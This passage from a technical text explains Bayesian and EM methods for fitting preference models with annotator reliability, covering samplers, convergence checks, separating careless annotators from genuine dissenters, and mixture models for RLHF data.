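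In the experiments, each language model wrote five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, and a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series ranked them. DPO and the pairwise RMJ version saw only the best and the worst response. The table gives win rates in percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, which two AI judges scored:

| Method | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini |
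|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| SimPO | 44.2 | 38.8 | 33.5 | 27.2 |
| Plackett-Luce, top two | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| RMJ, pairs | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| RMJ, top two | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

RMJ trained on the top two beats DPO by 12.8 points before length correction and 0.7 points after, so most of that gain probably comes from longer answers. On Arena-Hard, its lead over DPO disappears when GPT-5-mini is the judge. Results for two other language models are mixed. On Gemma-2-9B, DPO has the higher length-corrected rate (58.0% against 55.6%). On Mistral-7B, RMJ wins on that measure but loses to SimPO on Arena-Hard.

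The comparison with Plackett-Luce is more informative because both models used the same top-two choices and took the same time to train. RMJ scored higher in all four columns, by 0.9 to 5.3 points. But when the data contained only the favourite, Plackett-Luce had the better length-corrected rate (41.3% against 39.2%). Both did much better than DPO trained on all the pairs that the top-two ranking implies, which took 11.5 hours instead of 3.5 and reached only 33.0%. More detailed rankings did not keep improving RMJ's length-corrected rate, which fell from 42.0% with the top two to 39.9% with the top four.

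Tang and Feng suggest that the RMJ model does well because relying on order makes it robust to noisy feedback. Their experiments can't confirm this, because a single reward model produced all the labels, without the fatigue or random clicks of human annotators. One could test the explanation by reversing a known share of the labels and checking whether RMJ's lead over Plackett-Luce grows.

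## Fitting by sampling and checking the fit

The posterior for an annotator with seven right answers out of ten has a simple formula because it has one unknown. A ranking model with reliability parameters can have hundreds of unknowns. The guessing model has 140 for the IHQ image dataset, which has 28 items and 112 annotators. An analyst can quickly multiply prior and likelihood for any one setting of the unknowns, but turning the products into probabilities requires integrating over all settings. That integral has no formula because each label's probability combines two rewards and a reliability nonlinearly. A grid is also impractical, since ten values per unknown would give $10^{140}$ points.

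Analysts therefore sample values of the unknowns from the posterior. A Gibbs sampler redraws one group of unknowns at a time, given the current values of all the others, and repeats this for thousands of rounds. The analyst discards the early rounds, which still depend on the starting point, and treats the rest as draws from the posterior.

This works well only if each redraw is easy, and under Bradley-Terry it isn't, because the reward of one response has no standard distribution given all the other rewards. The solution is to add hidden variables chosen so that averaging over them gives back the original likelihood, which leaves the posterior of the rewards unchanged. Once the hidden variables have values, each group of unknowns follows a standard distribution. Each family of ranking models needs its own kind of hidden variable, except the Mallows family, which needs a different method.

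### Arrival times for Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce

Imagine that the responses run a race and that response $i$ arrives after an exponentially distributed time with rate $\lambda_i = e^{r_i}$. It then arrives first with probability $\lambda_i$ divided by the sum of all the rates. This is the Bradley-Terry probability for two responses and the first factor of the Plackett-Luce formula for more. Caron and Doucet built a Gibbs sampler on this idea in 2012. In the version for rankings that Grishina and colleagues give, every $\lambda_i$ has a gamma prior with shape $a$ and rate $b$, and each round has two steps:

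1. For every place in every ranking except the last, draw a waiting time from an exponential distribution. Its rate is the sum of the $\lambda$s of the responses not yet placed.
2. For every response, draw $\lambda_i$ from a gamma distribution. Its shape is $a$ plus the number of rankings in which the response did not come last, and its rate is $b$ plus all the waiting times during which the response was still unplaced.

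For a single ranking A, B, C, with current rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and $a = b = 1$, the first waiting time has rate 11.11 and averages 0.09. The second, when only B and C remain, has rate 3.72 and averages 0.27. If both waiting times equal their averages, the new $\lambda_A$ comes from a gamma distribution with mean 2/1.09 = 1.83. The means for B and C are 2/1.36 = 1.47 and 1/1.36 = 0.74. These means match the ranking's order but are much closer together than the current $\lambda$ values, because one ranking is little evidence against the prior.

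The guessing model adds one step, in which the sampler draws whether each label was a judgement or a guess. Only judgements count towards the rewards. Each annotator's $q$ then has a beta distribution. If 30 of someone's 40 labels are currently marked as judgements, Aczel and colleagues' prior gives this distribution a mean of 0.77. The scaling model does not fit this scheme because it raises each $\lambda$ to the power $\beta_s$, so the gamma distribution no longer applies.

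### Scores for Thurstone models

Under normal noise, the annotators' latent scores can themselves serve as the hidden variables. If the analyst knew the scores, estimating the rewards would be an ordinary regression. The sampler that Li and colleagues use for BARCW, their model with annotator weights, has four steps:

1. For each annotator and item, draw a new score from a normal distribution centred on the item's reward, with variance $1/w_j$. Restrict it to the interval between the scores of the items just above and just below in that annotator's ranking.
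2. Divide all the scores by a common random factor $\theta$.
3. Draw the feature weights and the leftover parts $\alpha_i$ together from a normal distribution, as in a Bayesian regression of the scores on the features.
4. For each annotator, draw the weight $w_j$ from the values 0.5, 1 and 2, with probability proportional to $w^{N/2} e^{-wQ_j/2}$, where $N$ is the number of items and $Q_j$ the sum of squared differences between the annotator's scores and the rewards.

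Step 2, the parameter expansion, rescales all the scores at once so that their overall spread can change in a single round. Without it, widely spread scores lead to widely spread rewards in step 3, which lead to widely spread scores in the next round, so the spread changes very slowly. An arbitrary scaling factor would make the sampler converge to the wrong distribution. With equal annotator weights, $\theta^2$ is $S$ divided by a random draw from a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per score, where $S$ is the variation in the scores that the rewards can't explain. Thirteen full rankings of 24 quarterbacks have 312 scores. If $S$ is 374, $\theta$ is about 1.1, and all the scores shrink by about 9%.

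In step 4 with nine items, if $Q_j$ is 9, the value expected for an annotator of weight 1, the weights 0.5, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. If $Q_j$ is 18, weight 0.5 has a probability of 0.80 and weight 2 has a probability near zero. The sampler can also get stuck at this step, because a high weight keeps the next scores close to the rewards, and scores close to the rewards make a high weight more likely.

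Drawing the scores takes most of the time. The orthodontic data, with 69 annotators and 108 cases, need 7,452 draws in every round.

### Pólya-Gamma variables for the scaling model

For the scaling model $\sigma(\beta_s\Delta)$, the hidden variable comes from an identity that Polson, Scott and Windle published in 2013. Let $d$ be the reward of the response the annotator chose minus the reward of the other, so that $d$ is negative when they chose the worse one, and let $\eta = \beta_s d$. Then

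$$\sigma(\eta) = \tfrac12\, e^{\eta/2} \int_0^\infty e^{-\omega\eta^2/2}\, p(\omega)\, d\omega,$$

where $p$ is the density of a positive random variable with a Pólya-Gamma distribution. Once $\omega$ has a value, the label contributes $e^{\eta/2 - \omega\eta^2/2}$, which is a normal curve in $\eta$. It counts as a measurement of $\eta$ with the result $1/(2\omega)$ and variance $1/\omega$. Since $\eta$ is a product, the curve is normal in the reliability when the rewards are fixed, and normal in the rewards when the reliabilities are fixed.

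Shejole and colleagues use these variables in an EM algorithm. Drawing at random instead gives a Gibbs sampler:

1. For each label, draw $\omega$ from its Pólya-Gamma distribution given the current $\eta$.
2. For each annotator, draw $\beta_s$ from a normal distribution with mean $\tfrac12\sum d \,/\, P$ and variance $1/P$, where $P = \sum \omega d^2 + 1/\sigma_\beta^2$ and $\sigma_\beta$ is the standard deviation of the prior.
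3. Draw all the rewards together from a normal distribution whose mean solves a system of linear equations.

The equations in step 3 describe a network of springs. Each label pushes the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses apart with force $\beta_s/2$, and a spring of strength $\omega\beta_s^2$ pulls them together. A label from an annotator with $\beta_s = 0$ adds no force and no spring. The prior acts as a weak spring attached to each reward, which keeps the system from drifting.

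Step 2 is short enough to do by hand. Suppose an annotator has labelled four pairs, with signed gaps of 2, 1, 1 and -1, so they got three right and one wrong. Their current $\beta$ is 1. The mean of $\omega$ is $\tanh(\eta/2)/(2\eta)$, which is 0.190 at a gap of 2 and 0.231 at a gap of 1 or -1. Half the sum of the gaps is 1.5. The sum of $\omega d^2$ is 0.190 × 4 + 0.231 × 3 = 1.455. Without a prior, the new $\beta$ is

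$$\frac{1.5}{1.455} = 1.03.$$

A standard normal prior adds 1 to the denominator and lowers the result to 1.5/2.455 = 0.61. Repeated with the same gaps, the update converges to 1.05 without the prior and 0.57 with it.

With these values of $\omega$, the sampler draws $\beta$ from a normal distribution with mean 0.61 and standard deviation 0.64. About 17% of such draws are negative, so four labels are too few to rule out that this annotator ranks in reverse.

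### Moves between orders for Mallows models

The main unknown in a Mallows model is an order, and no standard distribution can supply one. Vitelli and colleagues use the Metropolis-Hastings method, which proposes a small change and then accepts or rejects it at random. The acceptance rule ensures that, in the long run, the chain visits each order in proportion to its posterior probability. With a flat prior on the orders, a round looks like this:

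1. Pick an item at random, move it to a random place at most $L$ places away, and shift the items in between by one place. Vitelli and colleagues call this "leap-and-shift".
2. Compute $D$, the amount by which the move increases the total distance to the annotators' rankings. Accept the move with probability $\phi^D$ times a correction factor, or with certainty if the product exceeds 1.
3. Propose a new dispersion $\phi$, and accept or reject it in the same way, using a table of $Z(\phi)$ computed in advance.

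The correction factor is needed because an item near the top of the list can move to fewer positions than one in the middle, so some moves are more likely in one direction than the other. With three items, the factor is 1 for swaps of neighbours.

In the earlier example with three annotators and $\phi = 0.5$, moving the consensus from A, B, C to B, A, C raises the total distance from 1 to 2. The chain therefore accepts that move half the time and always accepts the reverse. As a result, it spends twice as long at A, B, C as at B, A, C, which matches their exact probabilities of 0.58 and 0.29.

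The step size $L$ needs tuning because long leaps are rarely accepted and short ones explore slowly. With many annotators, the chain rejects most proposals. For example, if 60 of 100 annotators put A above B and the two are adjacent in the current ranking, with A first, swapping them adds 20 to the total distance. At $\phi = 0.5$, the chain accepts about one such proposal in a million. Each proposal takes little computation, though, because under the footrule and Spearman distances the change in $D$ depends only on the items that moved.

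Metropolis-Hastings also works for Bradley-Terry without hidden variables. Grishina and colleagues describe a Bayesian version that uses it and estimates both the rewards and their spread.

### Averages instead of draws

An EM algorithm uses the same hidden variables, but replaces each draw of a hidden variable with its average and each draw of a parameter with its most probable value. The hand calculation above is one such update from BoRaEM, Shejole and colleagues' EM algorithm. BoRaEM first computes the average $\omega$ for every label, then alternates between updating the reliabilities and solving the spring equations for the rewards. It repeats both stages until the average log-likelihood improves by less than one millionth.

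The algorithm for BBQ, the guessing model of Aczel and colleagues, relates to Caron and Doucet's sampler in the same way. It counts each label as a fraction $\gamma$ of a judgement, replaces each waiting time by its average $1/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, and takes the peak of the gamma distribution instead of a draw:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \frac{(a-1) + \text{weighted wins of } i}{b + \sum_j (\text{weighted comparisons of } i \text{ and } j)/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)}.$$

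It stops when no reward changes by more than 0.0025 in a round.

EM avoids most of the sampler's computation because it stops when the estimates settle, while the sampler continues for thousands of rounds. EM also never lowers the function it maximises, so any decrease reveals a programming error. But EM returns only the peak of the distribution, which can be a poor summary. With $a = 1$, a response that never wins has a numerator of 0, so its reward falls to minus infinity. In the three-item example, the sampler gave C an average $\lambda$ of 0.74 from the same data and prior. Aczel and colleagues avoid the problem by setting $a$ to 5.

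EM also discards the uncertainty about the reliabilities, which is the larger loss. After the update with the prior, BoRaEM treats the $\beta$ of the annotator with four labels as exactly 0.61, so it predicts that they will choose the better response 77% of the time at a gap of 2. Averaging over the sampler's draws gives 72%. The difference is modest for one annotator, but a crowdsourced dataset can contain thousands of people with few labels, and an EM fit treats all their estimated reliabilities as known when it computes the rewards.

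An analyst can estimate some of the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means resampling annotators with replacement, refitting the model and measuring how much the ranking changes. Aczel and colleagues did this 10,000 times for each dataset except HUMAINE, where they did it 1,000 times because a single fit of the older Crowd-BT model took about 15 minutes. At that speed, 1,000 fits take over ten days on one processor, and 10,000 would take over three months.

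### How far the guarantees reach

Plain Bradley-Terry has a single best solution, up to the arbitrary zero point, as long as the comparisons link all the items and no group of items wins every comparison against the rest. Adding reliability parameters removes that guarantee. The proofs for BBQ and BoRaEM show that they converge to a stationary point, where small parameter changes do not improve the fit to first order. Such a point can be the best solution, a worse local peak or a saddle point.

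The scaling model has a bad stationary point where every reward and every $\beta$ is 0. When every reward is 0, the labels carry no information about reliability, so the prior sets every $\beta$ to 0. Then no label pushes any responses apart, and the rewards stay at 0. Shejole and colleagues start all rewards at 0 and all reliabilities at 0.8, but their published listing updates the reliabilities first. Followed literally, with the prior included, it would set everything to 0 in the first round. A reimplementation should therefore update the rewards first.

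Shejole and colleagues also prove the stronger result that, in each round, any local solution for the rewards and reliabilities is close to that round's best one. The proof assumes that all rewards lie within 0.1 of zero, so two rewards can differ by at most 0.2. At that gap, even an annotator with $\beta = 1$ picks the better response only 55% of the time. But the algorithm rescales the rewards to a root-mean-square size of 1, far outside the assumed range. The proof also requires that no annotator's comparisons form a loop, which rules out anyone who compares A with B, B with C and A with C.

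Even under these assumptions, "close" depends on an error term that vanishes only if a single set of rewards and reliabilities can put every chosen response ahead by a fixed amount (about 2) in every annotator's labels. This is impossible with noisy labels, so the bound can be loose. The bound also applies to one round at a time and does not show that the final estimate is near the best one overall. The better evidence that the algorithm works is that the results on FaceAge hardly changed when Shejole and colleagues varied the starting reliability.

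Under mild conditions, a Gibbs or Metropolis-Hastings chain is guaranteed to converge to the full posterior from any starting point, but the theory doesn't say how long this takes. A chain can spend an entire run near one solution and never reach another that is just as probable. For the Mallows sampler, Vitelli and colleagues add the condition that $Z(\phi)$ is exact.

### Checking a fit

The first safeguard is to run several chains from different starting points and compare them using R-hat, the square root of the ratio between the variance of all the draws together and the average variance within each chain. R-hat is close to 1 when the chains agree, and a common rule is to require a value below 1.01. If an annotator's $\beta$ averages 0.8 in one chain and -0.8 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each, R-hat is 4.1. If every chain starts at the same values, they may all settle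 in the same wrong place and still give an R-hat close to 1.

Chains can agree and still contain little information, because successive draws resemble each other. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would estimate the average equally well. If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.95 and the correlation fades geometrically, 10,000 draws are equivalent to about 256 independent ones. That is plenty for estimating an average reward, but it leaves the equivalent of only six draws beyond each end of a 95% interval, so the ends change from run to run. A plot of the draws against time then shows a slow drift instead of a fuzzy horizontal band. In ranking models, the overall spread of the rewards is usually the slowest quantity to explore, so it is useful to plot it separately.

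A chain stuck in the sign-flipped solution looks normal, with a steady average, a large effective sample size and the same fit to the labels. The analyst can detect the problem only by comparing chains, because some give the ranking and others give its reverse, with the sign of every $\beta$ flipped too. R-hat is then large for the rewards and the reliabilities but close to 1 for the products $\beta_s\Delta$. If a single chain jumps between the two solutions, all the average rewards end up near 0. The analyst can usually repair the draws by flipping the signs of all the rewards and $\beta$s in each draw where the average $\beta$ is negative.

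That repair fails when reversed annotators are as common as normal ones, as in Shejole and colleagues' simulations, which drew reliabilities uniformly from -1 to 1. The algorithm still scored well there, so either the draw happened to favour positive reliabilities or the scoring allowed for a reversed ranking.

Models that sort annotators into opinion groups have a similar problem, because the names of the groups are arbitrary. In the grouped version of BARC, the sampler reassigns one annotator at a time. The probability of joining an existing group grows with the group's size and with how well its rewards explain the annotator's scores, and the annotator always has some chance of starting a new group. During a long run, groups 1 and 2 can swap names. If that happened halfway through a run on the orthodontists, who split into groups of 45 and 24, averaging over the run would give both groups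 34.5 members and the same rewards. In a plot of the run, the two groups' rewards would suddenly exchange values. It is safest to report only quantities that don't depend on the names, such as the probability that two annotators belong to the same group. Li and colleagues' overall ranking also doesn't depend on the names, because it averages the rewards that apply to each annotator.

The checks so far concern the algorithm. To check whether the dataset's design can support the model, the analyst invents rewards and reliabilities, simulates labels for exactly the pairs that each real annotator saw, and fits the model to those labels. With 200 simulated annotators, about 190 of the 95% intervals for reliability should contain the true value, and a count outside 184 to 196 is suspicious. Too low a count suggests a programming error or intervals that ignore part of the uncertainty. If the intervals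 are accurate but nearly all as wide as the prior, the program works but the annotators have too few labels.

Aczel and colleagues ran a small check of this kind by simulating two equally good items, with 50 comparisons per annotator, and counting how often the items' 99% intervals failed to overlap. Over 10,000 trials, this happened slightly less than 1% of the time with BBQ, as intended, and about 0.1% of the time with Bayesian Bradley-Terry. When there are only two items and their rewards are centred on zero, the errors are equal and opposite, so 1% is the right target. With many items, the errors are closer to independent, and correct intervals of equal width would fail to overlap only about 0.03% of the time. Good results for two items therefore don't show that the intervals are right for a list of 28. The simulation also can't test the reliability estimates, because every annotator,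 however reliable, chooses at random between equally good items.

Predictive checks test the model against real labels. The analyst sets aside, say, a tenth of each annotator's labels, fits the model to the rest and compares the predicted probabilities with the annotators' choices. Annotators should have made about 80% of the choices that the model gives a probability of 80%. Overconfidence on easy pairs suggests the wrong kind of error term. If a scaling model predicts that annotators will be right 95% of the time at large gaps and they are right only 90% of the time, some of them are probably guessing. Detecting this difference takes a few hundred labels on easy pairs, since even with 400 the observed rate varies by about one percentage point by chance.

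For rankings, the analyst must hold out whole rankings rather than individual pairs, because a held-out pair may already be implied by the training data. If A over B and B over C are in the training data, A over C from the same ranking necessarily follows, so predicting it doesn't test the model. Predictive checks can't detect a sign flip.

The check for sensitivity to the prior comes last because it requires refitting a model that already works. In the hand calculation, the prior lowered $\beta$ from 1.03 to 0.61. With ten times as many labels in the same pattern, the prior would lower $\beta$ only to 0.96. Shejole and colleagues report stable rankings over a wide range of prior widths on FaceAge, where each annotator has 61 labels on average.

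The prior on the rewards can matter more. Aczel and colleagues refitted their models with different gamma priors. A shape of 5 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.47 for the rewards, and a shape of 100 corresponds to 0.10. For IHQ with a prior rate of 0.1, the table shows how often the refitted model picked the same best item as the reference ranking, and Kendall's tau between the model's ranking and the reference.

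| Prior shape | Best item, Bayesian Bradley-Terry | Best item, BBQ | Tau, Bayesian Bradley-Terry | Tau, BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76.9% | 99.1% | 0.924 | 0.928 |
| 20 | 92.6% | 99.8% | 0.922 | 0.923 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 0.904 | 0.907 |

At the shape used in the main experiments, 5, BBQ seems far better at finding the best item. With a tighter prior, the difference almost disappears, though the rest of the ranking gets somewhat worse. Much of this apparent advantage on this dataset therefore depends on the prior for the rewards. On a smaller image dataset, ConHa, the same change narrows the difference from 21 points to 5.

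Aczel and colleagues also varied the gamma prior's rate, but this should not affect the results, because the rate multiplies every $\lambda$ by the same constant and so leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. The results still differed by up to 3.7 points between rates for Bayesian Bradley-Terry on IHQ at a shape of 5, which gives an idea of how much variation comes from random resampling and the stopping rule.

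### Running times and larger problems

Fitting a reliability model by EM takes seconds. Shejole and colleagues timed several methods on a server with four A100 graphics processors. FaceAge has 9,150 items and 250,249 labels, and the reading-difficulty dataset Passage has 472 items and 11,763 labels. Times are in seconds:

| Method | FaceAge | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| BoRaEM | 6.6 | 8.3 |
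| Same likelihood, gradient descent | 83.1 | 77.7 |
| Crowd-BT | 138.2 | 84.3 |
| FactorBT | 169.4 | 100.9 |

The methods in the second and third rows fit the same scaling likelihood, so the Pólya-Gamma variables and the exact updates they allow are a likely reason why the running times differ by a factor of nine to thirteen. BoRaEM takes longer on Passage even though that dataset has a twentieth of the labels, which suggests that the number of rounds matters more than the amount of data at this size. Aczel and colleagues report that BBQ needs a few seconds on each of their datasets, the largest of which has 105,220 comparisons. They wrote BBQ in plain Python but compared it with an optimised C version of Crowd-BT.

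A sampler takes more computation because it needs many rounds. For FaceAge, one round of the Pólya-Gamma sampler takes 250,249 draws of $\omega$, 4,091 draws of reliabilities and one joint draw of 9,150 rewards. If a round took a tenth of a second, four chains of 10,000 rounds, run one after another, would take a little over an hour. That is a reasonable wait for a dataset that developers will use for months. The joint draw of the rewards becomes the bottleneck as the number of items grows, since a full table of the covariances between 9,150 rewards already fills about 670 megabytes, and ten times as many items would need a hundred times the space. This is less of a problem for language model preference data, because the sampler can draw the rewards for different prompts separately when each prompt has only a few responses of its own and the reliabilities are fixed.

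Approximations are used when the rewards no longer separate like this, especially when a neural network computes them and its weights are the unknowns. The Laplace approximation finds the best fit and centers a normal distribution on it, which is narrower when the posterior falls off more sharply. It is accurate with plenty of data. For 70 right answers out of 100, with a flat prior, it gives an interval of 0.61 to 0.79, almost the same as the exact one. But for 7 out of 10 it gives 0.42 to 0.98, while the exact interval is 0.39 to 0.89. It also describes only one of the two sign-flipped solutions.

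Aczel and colleagues use this approximation for their Crowd-BT intervals. They describe 99% intervals, which require multiplying the standard error by 2.58, but their formula uses 3.29, the value for a 99.9% interval. If the code does the same, those intervals are 28% too wide.

Variational methods choose a simple family of distributions, often one independent normal per unknown, and search for the member closest to the posterior. With Pólya-Gamma variables, the updates are much like those of EM but also track a variance for each estimate. In the hand calculation, if each gap were uncertain by 0.5, the estimate of $\beta$ would fall from 0.61 to about 0.56, because uncertain gaps are weaker evidence of reliability. Assuming independence can make the results overconfident. If two unknowns have a normal posterior with a correlation of 0.9, their approximate intervals are less than half as wide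 as they should be. Reliabilities and reward gaps can be correlated this strongly, since the labels in the scaling model depend only on their product.

A related method, expectation propagation, passes approximate summaries between the parts of a model. Li and colleagues cite a version for Plackett-Luce, and Vitelli and colleagues cite one that handles preference data and scales to very large datasets. An analyst can test any of these approximations by running a full sampler on a subset of the prompts and comparing the intervals.

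## Telling unreliable annotators from annotators who disagree

A reliability model counts any departure from the shared rewards as annotator error. That works if annotators want the same thing and differ only in how careful they are. If their tastes differ, careful annotators can get low reliability estimates because they are outnumbered.

### Seven who like brief answers, three who like detail

Suppose ten equally careful annotators compare pairs in which one answer is brief and the other detailed. Seven prefer the brief answer and three prefer the detailed one, all by a reward gap of 2, so each annotator picks their preferred answer 88% of the time.

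Plain Bradley-Terry pools the labels. Brief answers win 65% of comparisons, which gives them a reward lead of 0.63. The scaling likelihood $\sigma(\beta_s\Delta)$ fits far better, with a reward lead of 2 and a reliability of 1 for the seven annotators who prefer brief answers and -1 for the three who prefer detail. This reproduces everyone's choices exactly, so a predictive check on these labels would not reveal a problem. But the rewards are the same as if all ten people preferred brief answers, because the model counts each vote for detail as a vote for brevity. Crowd-BT also reverses the three annotators' votes, by setting their $\eta$ to 0. BBQ sets their $q$ to 0 and ignores their votes, and BARCW gives them its lowest weight.

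The ten people's own gaps average 0.7 × 2 - 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. Pooling comes fairly close to this, while the reliability model overstates the lead of brief answers by a factor of 2.5.

The three can lose their influence on other questions too. Suppose half the pairs differ in length and half in accuracy, and all ten annotators prefer the accurate answer by a gap of 2. The three then side with the majority on 88% of the accuracy pairs and 12% of the length pairs. Their overall agreement is 50%, which is what random labels would give, so the best fit sets their reliability to 0 and discards all their labels, including their sound judgements of accuracy.

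### Tests that separate the cases

The most direct test is to show an annotator the same pair twice. A careful annotator who picks their preferred answer 88% of the time repeats their choice on 79% of pairs, whichever answer they prefer, while a random clicker repeats it on 50%. With 20 repeated pairs, the careful annotator has an 89% chance of matching their earlier choice at least 14 times, and a random clicker has a 6% chance. The analyst should wait a few days before repeating a pair, so that people don't answer from memory, and should swap the two answers on the screen, because someone who always clicks left would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

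Annotators who interpret the task differently from others can still pass this test. A person who misread the instructions and picks the worse answer is as consistent as anyone, and so is a person who takes "helpful" to mean informative when others take it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that consistency checks can't find such differences, and suggest interviewing annotators or testing statistically whether an item works differently for different groups. If it does, the developer should rewrite the instructions instead of changing anyone's weight.

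Agreement between annotators is also informative, provided the analyst looks at each kind of question separately. In the example, two people would agree this often:

| Who is compared | Length pairs | Accuracy pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two people with the same taste | 79% | 79% |
| One who likes brevity, one who likes detail | 21% | 79% |
| A random clicker and anyone else | 50% | 50% |
| One who likes brevity, one who misread the task | 21% | 21% |

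Length pairs alone can't distinguish an annotator who prefers detail from one who prefers brevity but misread the task, but the accuracy pairs can. Averaged over both kinds of pair, an annotator who prefers detail agrees with the majority 50% of the time, the same rate as someone who clicks at random.

Analysts rarely know in advance which questions will divide people. They can fit a single shared reward, subtract each predicted probability from the actual label, and check whether length, format or topic predicts these residuals, or whether some annotators' residuals are correlated. A dispersion estimated for each prompt, as in MallowsPO, would show that people disagree about length but not that the same three people dissent each time. A pattern in the residuals is evidence of a shared cause, but it would look the same whether those three people value detail or judge by length without reading.

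The analyst can also compare models on held-out labels. With both kinds of pair in the data, the average loss per label would be 0.51 for plain Bradley-Terry, 0.46 for the scaling model and 0.37 for a model with two groups. On length pairs alone, the scaling model would match the two-group model, so the test also needs pairs on which the groups agree. The held-out labels should come from annotators who have other labels in the training data. For an annotator with no training labels, the two-group model can only average the two groups' predictions with 70:30 weights, which gives the same 65% as pooling.

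### Mixtures of annotator groups

A mixture model gives each group its own rewards. With $k$ groups, a finite mixture of Plackett-Luce models has the form

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \alpha_c\, P_{\mathrm{PL}}(\text{ranking} \mid r^{(c)}),$$

where $\alpha_c$ is the share of group $c$ and $r^{(c)}$ its rewards. An EM algorithm can fit it by alternating between two tasks. It computes the probability that each annotator belongs to each group, then refits each group's rewards with the labels weighted by those probabilities. In the example, one vote for a detailed answer raises the probability that a new annotator belongs to the smaller group from 30% to 76%, and a second raises it to 96%.

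Statisticians used such models on voters and other rankers long before language models. Li and colleagues, whose BARC model adds features to normally distributed latent scores, trace mixtures of Thurstone models to 1993 and mixtures of Plackett-Luce models to 2006. In both, the analyst must choose the number of groups. BARC's grouped version instead uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of groups. Under this prior, the $j$-th annotator starts a new group with probability $\gamma/(j+\gamma-1)$ and otherwise joins an existing one. With $\gamma = 1$, the expected number of groups is 2.9 for ten annotators and 4.8 for 69. Fitting the model to the rankings then raises or lowers that number.

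In the data from the 69 orthodontists, BARCW gave low or middling weights to most of the people whom the grouped version put in the smaller opinion group, so their rankings could reflect either unreliability or a different opinion. BARCW assumes that all annotators share one opinion, and the grouped version assumes that they are all equally reliable. Li and colleagues also describe a combined version, BARCMW, which gives every annotator both a group and a weight, so a careful dissenter can have a high weight within a small group. BARCMW needs many labels per person, because a careless annotator with few labels can look like a group of one.

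Random clickers can have a group of their own too, in which all responses have equal rewards, as in Johnson's weighted Plackett-Luce model.

### When rankings are too short to reveal the groups

Two different mixtures can produce the same rankings, and then no amount of data can show which is right. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses. Half the annotators rank them A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. If each person ranks only three of the four, the results are identical to those from a population split between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Three-response rankings show how many people put B above A and how many put D above C, but not whether they are the same people.

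*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao et al., 2016) shows that a mixture of $k$ Plackett-Luce models is not identifiable in general if the rankings have at most $2k-1$ items. Identifying two groups in general therefore requires rankings of at least four responses, and identifying three requires at least six. The proof uses $2k$ Plackett-Luce models whose probabilities cancel when half of them have positive weights and half negative. Moving the negative half to the other side of the equation gives two different mixtures of $k$ models with the same ranking probabilities. This proves only that some mixtures are ambiguous.

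The limit applies to anonymous rankings. If the analyst knows that the same person put B above A and later put D above C, pairwise comparisons are enough to group annotators with similar preferences. Annotator identifiers, which reliability models need anyway, are more useful than longer rankings for finding these groups.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested the limit on artificial data in which each response had one score per group. They trained a small language model on rankings of two to eight responses. With three or four groups, the model assigned rankings of two responses to groups no better than chance, but it recovered the groups from longer rankings. To lengthen short rankings, they generate extra responses with the untuned base model and place them below the ones that annotators ranked. When they scored the extra responses with trained ranking models, over 81% fell below the existing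 responses and none reached the top two.

The longer lists provably make the mixture identifiable when annotators could have placed any response near the top, but in practice the algorithm puts every generated response at the bottom by assumption. These placements give no information about which annotators think alike, so the benefit probably comes from giving the models a common set of poor answers to score low.

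The method still performed well on UltraFeedback, which contains rankings of four responses by four criteria, such as helpfulness and truthfulness. The team treated each criterion as a group. MoPLEx assigned 70.9% of rankings to the right group, while three earlier mixtures of Bradley-Terry models reached about 27%, close to the 25% expected by chance. MoPLEx also ordered 75.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.7% without the generated responses and 65.5% with a single group. The theorem requires rankings of at least eight responses for four groups, so the 70.7% suggests that sharing one network across prompts supplies information that the theorem doesn't account for.

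The task was also easier than real annotation because the team kept only prompts on which the criteria gave different rankings, and they knew the number of groups. They did not add careless annotators, so the experiment doesn't test whether a mixture can separate differences in taste from noise.

### What a single policy can recover

Finding the groups doesn't settle how one language model should serve them all. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue for maximising the average reward over groups, weighted by size. The zero point of each group's rewards is arbitrary, and they prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average gives the same order wherever the zero points are set.

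Maximising the reward of the worst-off group fails this test. Suppose brief answers have a reward of 2 and detailed answers a reward of 0 for one group, and the reverse for the other. Adding 5 to all the first group's rewards makes detailed answers the better choice for the worst-off group, while adding 5 to all the second group's makes brief answers better. Neither change affects any preference probability. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group must therefore first choose a zero point for each group's rewards by convention.

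Averaging people's estimated rewards still weights them partly by reliability, even when every person formally counts the same, because Bradley-Terry measures reward gaps relative to the noise in people's choices. If one group's members judge less precisely and this halves their estimated reward gaps, each member has half as much influence on the average.

Anonymous labels are not enough to find the average reward. Suppose seven people mildly prefer brief answers, by a reward gap of 1, and three strongly prefer detailed ones, by 4. Brief answers win 51.7% of comparisons, although the average reward is 0.5 higher for detailed ones. Ten people who all preferred brief answers by 0.07 would produce the same 51.7%. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the order of average rewards from such data.

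Like standard RLHF, DPO, which trains the policy directly on labels, follows the Borda count instead. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one group gives short, medium and long summaries rewards of 0, 1 and 4, another gives them 4, 1 and 0, and a third 0, 1 and 0. The average reward is 1.33 for short and long summaries and 1 for medium ones. But medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the others, so DPO prefers them, even though only the third group likes them best. The result also depends on which responses the developer samples. In another of their examples, raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses how DPO ranks the other two.

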